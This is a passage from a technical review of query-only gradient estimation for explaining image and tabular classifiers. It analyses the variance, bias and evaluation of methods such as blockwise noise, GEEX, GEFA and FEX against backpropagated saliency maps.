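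Ten steps with fresh noise would improve on this, and smoothed gradients may transfer better between networks. But it would still be surprising if such a weak estimate matched the true gradient. Either the estimates in the attacks were much more accurate than that, or their success on other networks is weak evidence that they were accurate.

### Cosine similarity with the true gradient

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the estimated gradient of the loss with the backpropagated one. They added noise to the whole image and varied the number of copies. In the next table, the linear prediction is the cosine of a centred estimate for a linear score on a 224 by 224 colour image. The ceiling is √(n/d), the limit for any estimate built from n random noise vectors.

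| Noisy copies | Measured | Linear prediction | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 11.4% | 25% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% | 63% | 82% |

The measured cosine is three times the ceiling for 10 copies and also above it for 100 copies. A curved score cannot explain this, because the ceiling applies to any weighted sum of the noise vectors, whatever the losses are.

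Ten copies can give a cosine of 2.6% only if the noise has at most about 14,800 independent values, roughly as many values as a colour image of 70 by 70 pixels contains. The noise may have had a lower resolution than the image, or the comparison may have used something other than the full lists of derivatives. Either way, the close match at 1,000 copies could be a coincidence.

With more copies, the measured cosine falls well below the prediction, and at 100,000 copies it is about a third of the predicted value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the poor accuracy but do not analyse it. The explanations below are inferred from the formulas for simpler classifiers, not taken from their preprint.

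Without centring, the full loss multiplies the noise, which adds error at every pixel. For a linear score, the uncentred formula gives the measured 20.5% at 100,000 copies if the loss is about 3.8 times the typical change that the noise causes in it. But with the same ratio, the formula gives only 6.6% at 10,000 copies and 2.1% at 1,000, well below the measured values, so the lack of centring cannot be the whole explanation.

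Because the loss is curved, the smoothed gradient may point in quite a different direction from the true one at a noise variance of 1.0. More copies bring the estimate closer to the smoothed gradient, so the cosine between the smoothed and true gradients limits how high the measured cosine can go. If that limit were 0.3, even an unlimited number of copies would not raise the measured cosine above 0.3. Curvature also adds variance, because the estimator multiplies the noise by the nonlinear changes in the loss as well as the linear ones.

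Together, the two causes could explain the low values at the end of the table, but not the shape of the whole curve. With a constant variance per copy and a fixed target, each tenfold increase in copies should multiply the cosine by about 3.2 at first and by progressively less after that. The measured factors are 1.2, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.8.

Comparing the same estimates with a backpropagated SmoothGrad map at the same noise scale would help to separate bias from variance, because both methods estimate the same smoothed gradient. A cosine similarity much higher than 20% would show that smoothing was the main cause of the gap, while one that stayed near 20% would show that variance was.

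### Adding noise to one block at a time

Zhang and colleagues propose blockwise noise to reduce the variance. Each copy gets noise only inside a randomly placed box, and the estimator becomes

estimate = (1/(nqσ²)) Σ f(x + Jₖ ⊙ zₖ) (Jₖ ⊙ zₖ)

Here Jₖ is a mask with ones inside the box of copy k and zeros outside it, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A given pixel lies inside the box with probability q. For a grid of 3 × 3 blocks, q is 1/9, so about 111 of 1,000 copies add noise to any given pixel. Dividing by q makes up for the other copies, which contribute nothing to that pixel's estimate. As σ approaches zero, the average estimate approaches the true gradient.

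Smaller boxes gave much higher cosines:

| Relative size of the box | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true gradient | 14.8% | 17.5% | 22.1% | 26.3% | 38.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report a maximum improvement of 10.7 points over whole-image noise, which matches the gap between the 30% box and whole-image noise with 10,000 copies. The best result, 38.5%, is 30.7 points above whole-image noise with 1,000 copies and 18.0 points above whole-image noise with 100,000.

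### Blockwise noise with equal numbers of passes

The proof that blocks reduce variance considers one pixel and only those copies in which the pixel gets noise. For a nearly linear score, each such copy has a variance of about

f²/σ² + q‖g‖²

compared with f²/σ² + ‖g‖² for noise on the whole image. The first part comes from the height of the score, and the second from the effects of other pixels, of which only those in the same box now matter. If both methods add noise to the pixel equally often, the blockwise estimate therefore has the lower variance.

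But a box covers a given pixel in only a fraction q of the copies. To add noise to it equally often, the blockwise method needs 1/q times as many forward passes, which is nine times as many for the 3 × 3 grid. With n passes for both methods, the blockwise variance is about

(1/(nq)) [f²/σ² + q‖g‖²] = (1/n) [f²/(qσ²) + ‖g‖²]

The saving on other pixels' effects cancels exactly, and the error from the height of the score is 1/q times larger. For the linear example with a logit of 10, σ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 10, the standard deviation at each pixel is:

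| Noise | Forward passes | Not centred | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1,000 | 3.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 × 3 blocks | 1,000 | 9.49 | 0.32 |
| Whole image | 9,000 | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 × 3 blocks | 9,000 | 3.16 | 0.11 |

The proof compares the first and last rows, between which the uncentred error falls only from 3.18 to 3.16. For the same number of passes, using blocks triples the uncentred error but does not change the centred error.

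These figures assume that the gradient is spread evenly over the image. If it lies mostly in one block, centred blockwise noise moves the error into that block. The total squared error and the cosine do not change, but the map may look better because the rest of it no longer contains errors caused by distant pixels.

The reported cosines suggest that the runs with smaller boxes also used more passes. The ceiling of √(n/d) applies to blockwise noise too, so a cosine of 38.5% needs at least about 22,300 passes on an image of this size. Even if the noise had only 14,800 independent values, that cosine would need about 2,200 passes, more than the standard setting of 1,000.

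If every pixel got noise in 1,000 copies, as in the proof, the number of passes depends on whether "relative size" means the box's side length or its area. If it means side length, the smallest box covers 1% of the image and the estimate takes 100,000 passes. Whole-image noise reached a cosine of 20.5% with that many passes, so blocks would have nearly doubled it. If it means area, the estimate takes only 10,000 passes, for which the cosine's ceiling is 26% on a full-resolution image. Side length fits better because the blocks' cosine was above that ceiling, but the measurements with 10 and 100 copies also exceeded the ceiling, so any such inference is uncertain.

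### Do smaller blocks help by smoothing less?

For a linear score, blocks have no advantage for the same amount of computation. Any real advantage must come from the score's curvature, and one likely reason is that blocks smooth the score less. Adding noise to the whole image typically moves it a distance of σ√d from the original, while adding noise to a fraction q of the pixels moves it σ√(qd). For σ = 1, the distance is 388 for the whole image, 129 for one of nine blocks and 39 for a box that covers 1% of the image.

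Using blocks also reduces the bias. The approximate bias, (σ²/2)∇(Δf), sums second derivatives over the pixels that get noise, so only pixels in the box contribute. If all parts of the image contribute equally, the bias falls by the factor q.

Noise on the whole image with a scale of σ√q would give the same approximate bias and, according to the formula above, the same variance for the same number of passes. In this approximation, a 3 × 3 grid with a noise variance of 1 is equivalent to whole-image noise with a variance of 1/9. For standardised pixels, that is a σ of about 8% of the pixel range instead of 23%.

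The equivalence is not exact for real networks. In a convolutional network, a pixel's derivative probably depends most on nearby pixels, which usually lie in the same box. Blocks would then remove less of the bias than whole-image noise of scale σ√q.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of copies and the size of the boxes in these tests, but not the noise scale, so their results do not show whether blocks are better than using less noise. Centring would have made it practical to use less noise, but would have required one extra pass per gradient.

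### Later work

Research on explanations from estimated gradients has continued without the blockwise method. In *GEFA*, Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025) add up gradient estimates along a path from a reference input and extend the approach from images to any type of input.

Four of the preprint's six authors later worked on training. In *FLOPS*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tune vision transformers without backpropagation and ask how to divide a fixed number of queries among the training images. Earlier methods gave every image the same number, even though some images' gradients are harder to estimate. They show that, under their assumptions, the best division minimises the sum, over all images, of each image's variance per query divided by its number of queries. A simpler version uses only the loss, and randomly halves the usual number of queries for some of the images whose loss is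 below the batch average. With the best division, they reduced the average to 20 queries per image.

The same principle suggests a better way to use blocks in saliency maps, by dividing the copies unevenly among them. For a linear score and centred noise, the squared error within a block is proportional to the squared length of the gradient in that block, divided by the number of copies used for it. The total error is smallest when the number of copies for each block is proportional to the gradient's length there. If the entire gradient lies in one of nine blocks, using all 1,000 copies for that block gives a cosine of 24%, compared with 8% for an even division.

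Finding the important blocks takes few passes, because when noise is added to one block, the standard deviation of the class score is σ times the length of the gradient in that block. Twenty noisy copies for each of the nine blocks, or 180 in all, would be enough to estimate each standard deviation to within about 16%. If the gradient is about equally long in every block, dividing the passes unevenly brings no gain.

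## Estimated gradients added up along a path: GEEX and GEFA

Even an exact gradient can fail to show which feature decides a classifier's output. Cai and Wunder illustrate this with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose value depends only on the feature x. The table uses x = −3 as the reference input, where the score is 0.047.

| Input x | Score | Rise since x = −3 | True gradient | Smoothed gradient, σ = 1 |
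|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.250 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.950 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The gradient shrinks as the feature contributes more to the score. Smoothing hardly helps at x = 6, because noise with σ = 1 almost never moves the input back to the steep part of the curve. Using more noisy copies does not help either, since it only brings the estimate closer to 0.004.

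Cai and Wunder require explanations to satisfy sensitivity, a rule from Integrated Gradients. If the input and the reference differ in a single feature and get different scores, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Using the true gradient as the attribution breaks this rule when the score stops rising once it reaches 1, because the gradient beyond that point is exactly zero. It does not strictly break the rule for the sigmoid, whose gradient never quite reaches zero.

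### How GEEX works

Integrated Gradients solves the problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. Between x = −3 and x = 6, the sigmoid's derivative averages 0.106, and multiplying this by the distance of 9 gives 0.950, the whole rise in the score. The method needs backpropagation, however. Cai and Wunder's GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation) replaces the backpropagated gradients with likelihood-ratio estimates:

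1. Draw a random number α between 0 and 1, which picks a point on the line from the reference input r to the image x.
2. Add Gaussian noise z to that point.
3. Run the result through the classifier once and record the class score.
4. Multiply the noise by the score and divide by σ².
5. Repeat n times and average the products.
6. Multiply each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's values in the image and in the reference.

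As a formula, the attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × (1/n) Σ f(r + αₖ(x − r) + zₖ) zₖᵢ/σ²

(The path formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of α, which is a slip.)

The weights zₖᵢ/σ² depend only on the noise. A user can therefore generate the noise vectors once and reuse them for every image, which makes it practical to spend more computation on choosing them well. Cai and Wunder use mirrored pairs and mention orthogonal directions as another option.

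### Why one query per point is enough

The obvious way to estimate Integrated Gradients is to choose points on the line, estimate the gradient at each and average the results. Zhang and colleagues did this with 50,000 queries per map. A user who can make fewer queries has to divide them between the number of points and the number of copies at each point. Too few points misrepresent the curve between them. On the sigmoid, for example, exact derivatives at five equally spaced points ending at x = 6 give an attribution of 0.900 instead of 0.950, and two points give 0.68. If there are too few copies, the gradient estimate at each point has a large random error.

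GEEX merges the two averages, so that every query has its own point. One noisy copy says almost nothing about the gradient at its point, but nobody needs that gradient. The explanation only uses the average along the line, and independent errors cancel in that average wherever on the line they arise. With n queries, and before multiplying by xᵢ − rᵢ, the variance for one feature is

(1/n) [average of V(α) + variance of g(α)]

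where g(α) is the smoothed gradient at position α and V(α) is the variance of a single noisy copy there. Separate estimates with the same total number of queries have the first part too. The second part is the price of choosing the points at random. For the sigmoid with σ = 1 and no mirrored pairs, it adds only about 1% to the variance, and in exchange the error from gaps between points disappears.

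Merging saves queries because no single point needs enough copies for an accurate gradient of its own, but it does not make each query more informative. If the variance is similar along the line, GEEX with 1,000 queries is about as precise as a plain gradient estimate with 1,000 copies, and increasing the number of queries to 50,000 would still cut the variance by a factor of 50.

Cai and Wunder prove a related result for any stretch of the line where the score is linear. The average of m single-copy estimates made anywhere on that stretch is as precise as one estimate made from m copies at some single point on it.

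### Completeness

An explanation is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference in score between the input and the reference. If a photograph scores 0.9 and the reference, a blurred copy, scores 0.1, the pixel attributions should sum to 0.8. Each attribution can then be read as a share of that difference, unlike the entries of a plain gradient.

Cai and Wunder prove that GEEX is complete as the number of queries grows. With finitely many queries, the sum has a random error. For the sigmoid at x = 6, with σ = 1 and 5,000 queries, the attribution has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Using mirrored pairs reduces this to about 0.03.

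A second error remains however many queries the user makes. At a fixed noise scale, the estimated gradient converges to the gradient of the smoothed score F, not to the true gradient as the proof assumes. The sum of the attributions therefore converges to F(x) − F(r). For the sigmoid, this is 0.927 with σ = 1 and 0.948 with σ = 0.3, while the correct value is 0.950. Exact completeness requires both infinitely many queries and a noise scale that shrinks to zero.

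The same applies to the rule that a feature with no effect on the model should get an attribution of zero. In any actual run of GEEX, random error gives such a feature a small positive or negative value. A pixel with the same value in the image and the reference always gets exactly zero, even with a single query, because step 6 multiplies its average by zero.

This has a drawback when the reference is black. Cai and Wunder's maps suggest that a classifier of clothing photographs distinguishes trousers from dresses by the dark gap between the legs. With a black reference, no pixel in that gap can receive an attribution, so the map for a pair of trousers shows the legs on either side.

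### Design and results of the deletion tests

The experiments used 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 299-by-299-pixel photographs from ImageNet. A small convolutional network classified the greyscale images, and Inception-v3 classified the photographs. GEEX, RISE, LIME and the plain gradient estimate each had 5,000 queries per image. The noise scale was 1.0 for the greyscale images, whose pixels are mostly either black or white, and 0.3 for the photographs. The reference was a black image for the greyscale images and a blurred copy of the original for the photographs.

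The table gives the average relative drop in the class score in the deletion tests, so a larger drop is better. The tests replaced removed pixels with either values from the reference or random Gaussian noise.

| Data set and replacement | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | GEEX | RISE | LIME | Plain estimate | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, reference | 0.943 | 0.884 | 0.947 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.309 |
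| MNIST, random | 0.942 | 0.845 | 0.949 | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.852 | 0.370 |
| Fashion-MNIST, reference | 0.928 | 0.840 | 0.935 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.357 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 0.922 | 0.834 | 0.936 | 0.871 | 0.809 | 0.834 | 0.429 |
| ImageNet, reference | 0.881 | 0.378 | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.916 | 0.856 | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.729 | 0.743 |

GEEX beats the other query-only methods in every row. It also beats Integrated Gradients on the small images, by 0.003 to 0.014, and loses to it on ImageNet, where its score approached that of Integrated Gradients as Cai and Wunder increased the number of queries. (Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, reported that estimated maps beat backpropagated ones on ImageNet.)

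The number of features explains much of the difference between the data sets. For a linear score, an estimate from 2,500 mirrored pairs of independent noise vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the true gradient on an image of 784 pixels, but only 0.10 on a photograph with 268,203 values.

Cai and Wunder attribute the small wins over Integrated Gradients to GEEX's denser sampling of the line. That is plausible, but GEEX's heavy smoothing of the score, at σ = 1.0, could matter just as much. Running Integrated Gradients on noisy inputs, with many more points, would separate the two explanations.

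Cai and Wunder blame saturation for the plain estimate's ImageNet scores, which are slightly below those of random order. When blurred values replace the pixels, SmoothGrad does no better even though it uses exact gradients, so estimation error cannot be the main reason for the low scores there. But when random values replace the pixels, SmoothGrad clearly beats random order, which saturation alone does not explain.

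Step 6 may account for part of GEEX's advantage. Blurring barely changes a pixel in a smooth patch of sky, so removing that pixel in the blurred version of the test has almost no effect. GEEX and Integrated Gradients multiply by the difference from the blurred copy, so they give such pixels attributions near zero. SmoothGrad and the plain estimate may rank them near the top. Multiplying even a random map by this difference would move many of the pixels that blurring changes most to the top of the ranking. The experiments did not include the plain estimate multiplied by the difference, so they do not show how much of the advantage comes from the path.

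Deletion tests also give the network images unlike those it was trained on. The ROAR test is meant to avoid this by retraining the classifier on images with their top-ranked pixels removed. Many popular methods did no better on this test than a random ranking of pixels.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of that result to the signs of the attributions. Removing pixels from the highest attribution downwards leaves the strongly negative ones, which often lie on the object, and a retrained network learns to use them. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. In one example with 90% of the pixels removed, the retrained network was over 20% more accurate when Integrated Gradients' top pixels were kept than when they were removed. The same concern applies to GEEX, whose attributions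 can also be positive or negative.

### Noise that moves neighbouring pixels together

For ImageNet, Cai and Wunder blur each noise vector before adding it, using a 5 by 5 Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels, and rescale the result so that the noise on each pixel keeps its strength. The noise on adjacent pixels then has a correlation of about 0.58, so the pixels tend to brighten and darken together, and the noise is more likely to wipe out a small pattern such as an edge. Luo and colleagues made the opposite choice.

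Cai and Wunder acknowledge that the estimator assumes independent noise, and they describe the blurring as a trade-off between usefulness and correctness. Stein's lemma gives the exact effect when the weights remain z/σ², as for independent noise:

1. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the blurred noise. It has σ² on its diagonal and positive entries for neighbouring pixels.
2. By the lemma, E[f(x + z) z] = Σ E[∇f(x + z)].
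3. Dividing by σ² gives (Σ/σ²) E[∇f(x + z)], the smoothed gradient multiplied by the matrix of correlations.

Each pixel's estimate is therefore its own derivative plus its neighbours' derivatives, each multiplied by the correlation. In other words, the result is a blurred gradient. Take the three-pixel logit 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0x₃ + 1, and suppose that adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.5 and the outer two have none. Instead of (2, −3, 0), the estimator converges to

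(2 − 1.5, 1 − 3 + 0, −1.5 + 0) = (0.5, −2, −1.5)

The third pixel has no effect on the score, yet it now ranks second. More queries would only make this wrong answer more precise.

The scale of the estimate also changes. With Cai and Wunder's filter, the correlations around a pixel add up to about 6, so the estimate is about six times too large wherever the gradient is constant over a wide patch. The attributions then no longer add up to the difference in score, even in the limit.

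The correct weights, Σ⁻¹z, would remove the blur but also the benefit. The filter weakens fine patterns in the noise much more than coarse ones, and the correct weights undo this by magnifying fine patterns in the estimate, including those that are just error.

The blur lowers the variance of the estimate. If the gradient is constant over wide patches, the estimate is as accurate as if the photograph had about 45,000 values instead of 268,203. For a linear score and 2,500 mirrored pairs, the cosine then rises from 0.10 to 0.23. If the derivatives change sign from one pixel to the next, blurring cancels them and makes the estimate worse.

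### GEFA: explaining inputs that cannot take small noise

GEEX works only with inputs that can change by small amounts. A pixel can be 0.1 brighter, but adding 0.1 to the word "refund" or to the job title "teacher" makes no sense. In GEFA (Gradient-estimation-based Explanation For All), Cai and colleagues therefore estimate gradients in a proxy space, a set of artificial coordinates that stand in for the input. They also prove that the method's attributions are unbiased estimates of Shapley values.

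Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the total proceeds of a joint project among its players. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) defines a player's value as the average amount by which the total rises when that player joins, if the players join one at a time in random order. For a classifier, the players are features and the total is the class score with only some of the features present. An absent word might be replaced with a blank, and an absent income with a typical value.

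Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute. Twenty words have about a million combinations, and Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* that the number of model evaluations generally grows exponentially with the number of features. They describe KernelSHAP as the most widely used way to approximate the values.

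The link to gradients comes from a construction by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes. Each feature i is present with probability pᵢ, and G(p) is the average class score under these probabilities. G is smooth in p even if the classifier is discontinuous, and the features can be words as well as pixels. By Owen's theorem, the Shapley value of feature i is the average of ∂G/∂pᵢ along the line from p = (0, …, 0), where every feature is absent, to p = (1, …, 1), where every feature is present. This is Integrated Gradients applied to presence probabilities, and it has the properties that Cai and colleagues report for GEFA.

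### A two-feature AND

Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant has both.

If the job is added first, the score stays at 0, then rises to 1 when the guarantor is added, so the guarantor is credited with 1. If the guarantor is added first, the job is credited with 1. Each feature gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so both Shapley values are 1/2.

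The path gives the same answer. Both features are present with probability p₁p₂, so G(p) = p₁p₂ and ∂G/∂p₁ = p₂. On the line where both probabilities equal t, this derivative is t, and its average over t from 0 to 1 is 1/2. By symmetry, the second feature also gets 1/2. The two values add up to 1, the difference in score. The gradient at the end of the line is (1, 1), whose entries add up to twice that difference, and the gradient at the start is (0, 0).

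It takes one query per draw to estimate these values:

1. Draw t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Keep each feature with probability t and remove it otherwise.
3. Query the model once.
4. Multiply the score by 1/t for every feature that is present and by −1/(1 − t) for every absent one.
5. Average over many draws.

The weights in step 4 are the score function again. A feature is present with probability t, and the derivative of ln t is 1/t. It is absent with probability 1 − t, and the derivative of ln(1 − t) is −1/(1 − t). In the AND example, the classifier's output is nonzero only for draws that keep both features. These occur with probability t² and have weight 1/t, so they contribute t² × 1/t = t on average. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives 1/2. Unlike GEEX, this procedure adds no Gaussian noise, so it has no smoothing bias and is correct on average for any number of queries.

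The weights grow without limit as t approaches 0 or 1, which makes the estimator's variance infinite for many models, such as one that requires a job or a guarantor but not both. Replacing each weight with its average over all the values of t that could have produced the same selection of features fixes this. If k of d features are present, the weights become (d + 1)/k for those present and −(d + 1)/(d − k) for those absent, which are always finite.

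### Redundant features

Saturation arises in this setting when features duplicate each other. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) works out Owen's formula for scores where each feature independently has some chance of being sufficient. With two features that each have a chance of 0.9, the score with both present is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Removing either one lowers the score only to 0.90, so the gradient at the full input is 0.09 for each. Along the path, the derivative for each feature is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9t), which averages 0.495. The two averages add up to the full score of 0.99, while the two gradients at the full input add up to only 0.18.

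Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can still disagree, because Owen's construction treats each feature as either fully present or fully absent. For the score x₁²x₂, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to the first feature and 1/3 to the second, and GEEX approaches the same values as σ shrinks. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because they depend only on inputs where each feature is 0 or 1, and x₁²x₂ equals x₁x₂ at all of those inputs. Leaving out intermediate inputs such as (0.5, 0.5) loses nothing when the features are words or job titles, which have no intermediate values.

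### Using each query for every feature

Earlier samplers based on Owen's formula compute marginal contributions. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) averages the difference in score between a random subset with feature i and the same subset without it. Each pair of queries gives information only about feature i. Cai and colleagues argue that computing marginal contributions can waste information, and they report that their method produces better explanations than such samplers in quantitative tests across various settings.

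The argument holds in the AND example. Four queries, split into one pair per feature, give each value a variance of 0.25. Using all four queries for both features, with the finite weights above, lowers the variance to 0.125.

Marginal contributions can be more accurate than weighted scores. If the score is a sum of separate contributions from the features, one marginal contribution gives a feature's value exactly, so 2d queries are enough for d features. Weighted scores still have random error after 2d queries, because the other features' contributions get mixed in. The same trade-off exists between changing one pixel at a time and adding noise to the whole image. GEFA's approach should do best when there are too many features to test separately, or when the features interact strongly.

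*Proxy Gradient Estimation for Black-Box Feature Attribution* (2026), a doctoral defence announcement from Freie Universität Berlin, presents the proxy gradient as a link between gradient-based and game-theoretic explanations. It describes models that combine several types of input as a promising application.

### FEX: training a network to explain

GEEX and GEFA start again with every new input. Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, use the score-function formula to train a second network that produces explanations. Their method, FEX, works like Williams's REINFORCE, with an image as the situation and a mask as the action:

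1. The explainer network looks at an image and gives each feature a probability of being kept.
2. A random mask keeps or removes features with these probabilities.
3. The classifier scores the masked image. The reward is this score divided by the number of features kept, so small masks that preserve the score earn the most.
4. Training changes the explainer's weights in proportion to the reward, minus a prediction of the average reward, times the derivative of the log probability of the mask.

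Subtracting the predicted reward is a form of centring. The derivative in step 4 is with respect to the explainer's weights, so FEX never estimates the classifier's input gradient. Its explanation is the list of probabilities from step 1.

Pan and colleagues trained the explainer on 1.3 million ImageNet images, which took about five hours on one A100 GPU. They then masked pixels from most to least important and measured the area under the classifier's accuracy curve, where lower is better. FEX scored 0.322, Integrated Gradients 0.428, RISE 0.504 and random order 0.635. The comparison puts RISE at a disadvantage because it had only 100 queries per image, while Zhang and colleagues gave it 8,000. When trained on 50,000 images, FEX scored 0.357.

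Explaining 1,000 predictions took FEX 7 seconds and RISE 260 seconds, but training FEX also requires queries. The best version used five masks per image, so one pass through 1.3 million images takes at least 6.5 million queries. GEEX, at 5,000 queries per image, could explain 1,300 images with that many. For someone who pays by the query, training such an explainer makes sense only if they have more than 1,300 images to explain and a large collection of similar images to train on.

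## Image tests in which estimated maps score better than true gradients

Zhang and colleagues' saliency maps made from estimated gradients scored better on the deletion and insertion tests than maps made from true gradients, even though the estimated and true gradients barely point in the same direction. With 1,000 noisy copies, their cosine similarity was 7.8%. Cai and Wunder also tested plain gradient estimates on ImageNet photographs, but removing pixels in the order given by the estimated map lowered the class score no more than removing them at random.

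Researchers have offered several reasons why an inaccurate map might score well. The smoothed gradient may be a better explanation than the true one. The true gradients of deep networks may contain fine-grained noise, so that any blurring improves them. Or the tests may give high scores to some maps for reasons that have little to do with the classifier.

### How the two experiments differ

| | Zhang and colleagues | Cai and Wunder |
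|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B | Inception-v3 |
| Features per image | 150,528 | 268,203 |
| Noise | σ = 1.0, independent, in one block at a time | σ = 0.3, blurred, on the whole image |
| Forward passes per estimate | 1,000, without centring | 5,000, in mirrored pairs |
| Replacement for removed pixels | Blank | Blurred copy or random values |
| Unsmoothed true gradient | Tested | Not tested |
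| Random order | Not tested | Tested |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues mainly compare the estimate with the unsmoothed true gradient, which Cai and Wunder did not test. The plain estimate does not clearly beat backpropagated SmoothGrad in either paper. It was 1.4 points worse on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In Cai and Wunder's tests, the two tied when blurred values replaced the pixels, and the estimate did clearly worse when random values replaced them.

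The papers seem to disagree on whether an estimated map is better than a random order. Zhang and colleagues did not test a random order as a control, but comparing their deletion and insertion tests provides a rough substitute. Removing a random 30% of the pixels leaves the same kind of image as inserting a random 70% into a blank one, so a random order gets the same score on both tests, on average, if both use the same blank values. Their insertion score exceeds their deletion score by about 45 points for the plain true gradient and 46 for its estimate, so both maps appear to be far better than random.

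This is hard to reconcile with the number of copies. With 1,000 full-resolution noise vectors, the map's cosine similarity to either the true gradient or the smoothed one is at most about 8%. More than 99% of the map's squared length would then be error, and its ranking of the pixels should be almost random. The formulas predict Cai and Wunder's result but not Zhang and colleagues'.

Two details could explain the discrepancy. If the insertion test started from a blurred image, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' original version, even a random order would score higher on insertion than on deletion. Alternatively, the noise may have had a lower resolution than the image, which would also explain the impossibly high cosines for 10 and 100 copies. Coarser noise leaves fewer values to estimate, so the map would be more accurate but made up of patches.

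### Smoothed against true gradients

Smilkov and colleagues supported SmoothGrad in 2017 mainly with example maps, which they judged by eye. The smoothed maps followed the outlines of objects more closely. But a map that looks right to a person may still misrepresent what the classifier used, since the classifier might have recognised a boat by the water around it.

Zhang and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient, using backpropagation for both and so avoiding estimation error. SmoothGrad scored better on all four networks, by an average of 1.2 points for deletion and 2.4 for insertion. Averaged over both tests, smoothing the exact gradient gained 1.75 points, while replacing it with a likelihood-ratio estimate gained 0.39. Smoothing could therefore explain the estimated map's whole advantage, with estimation error cancelling most of the benefit. But an estimate consisting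 almost entirely of error should have lost much more than the 1.4-point difference between these gains. The preprint's withdrawal is another reason not to rely on these numbers.

More recent evidence comes from Integrated Gradients. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) replace the usual black reference image with Gaussian noise, limited to the range of pixel values. Halfway between this reference and the photograph, the image has half the photograph's contrast, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 18% of the pixel range. That noise level is within the range Smilkov and colleagues recommended, so the method averages gradients over noisy images much as SmoothGrad does.

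Averaging the results over several noise references ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. Part of the improvement over a black reference comes from allowing dark pixels to receive an attribution, not from smoothing. To separate the effects, Kavak and Wachinger compared averaging over many noise references with averaging over equally many randomly varied paths from a single noise reference, using the same amount of computation. Averaging over many references did better on every measure. This supports averaging over noise, but the method also multiplies the gradient by the difference from the reference, so the result does not show that a plain smoothed gradient beats a plain true one.

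### Fine-grained noise in true gradients

A gradient is noisy if it changes abruptly between nearly identical inputs, or between neighboring pixels in a single map. Averaging it over noisy copies of the input reduces the first kind of noise, and blurring the finished map reduces the second.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) examines how gradients change between inputs, using the autocorrelation function, which measures how similar the gradients are at points a given distance apart. In deep networks that simply stack one layer on another, the gradients become indistinguishable from white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, keep more structure. When these networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, the correlation falls in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the depth,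 so making the network four times deeper only halves the correlation.

Zhang and colleagues' networks all have some kind of skip connection, but Inception-v3 has none. If shattering were the main problem, smoothing should matter most on Inception-v3. Yet Cai and Wunder found that SmoothGrad did no better than a random order on that network when they replaced pixels with blurred values. They did not test the plain gradient, so smoothing may still have improved on it, but not enough to make the map useful on that test.

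*Saliency strikes back* (2023) introduces FORGrad, which reduces noise within a gradient map by removing its high frequencies, the light-and-dark patterns that repeat at short intervals across the image. One example uses a cut-off of 80, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered. With this filtering, gradient methods produce maps that perform about as well as those of methods that only query the model. FORGrad also improves SmoothGrad maps, which suggests that averaging over noisy copies of the image leaves some high-frequency noise.

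Filtering should help estimated gradients even more, because the error from independent noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. If the cut-off keeps an 80 by 80 block of the 224 by 224 frequencies, 13% of the error remains. For a linear score whose gradient lies within that block, 1,000 centred copies would give a cosine similarity of 0.22 instead of 0.08.

The likelihood-ratio estimator does not do this filtering by itself. With independent noise, it adds fine-grained error that makes the estimated map grainier than the true gradient. Blurring can therefore explain Zhang and colleagues' results only if their noise had a low resolution.

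Cai and Wunder blurred their noise, which also blurs the estimated gradient. Their filter weakens patterns that repeat every five pixels by about half relative to coarse ones. This is similar in strength to FORGrad's example, if 224 is the full width of the frequency range. Their plain estimate still did no better than a random order, so blurring alone is not enough when a map is mostly error.

### Which maps score well on the tests

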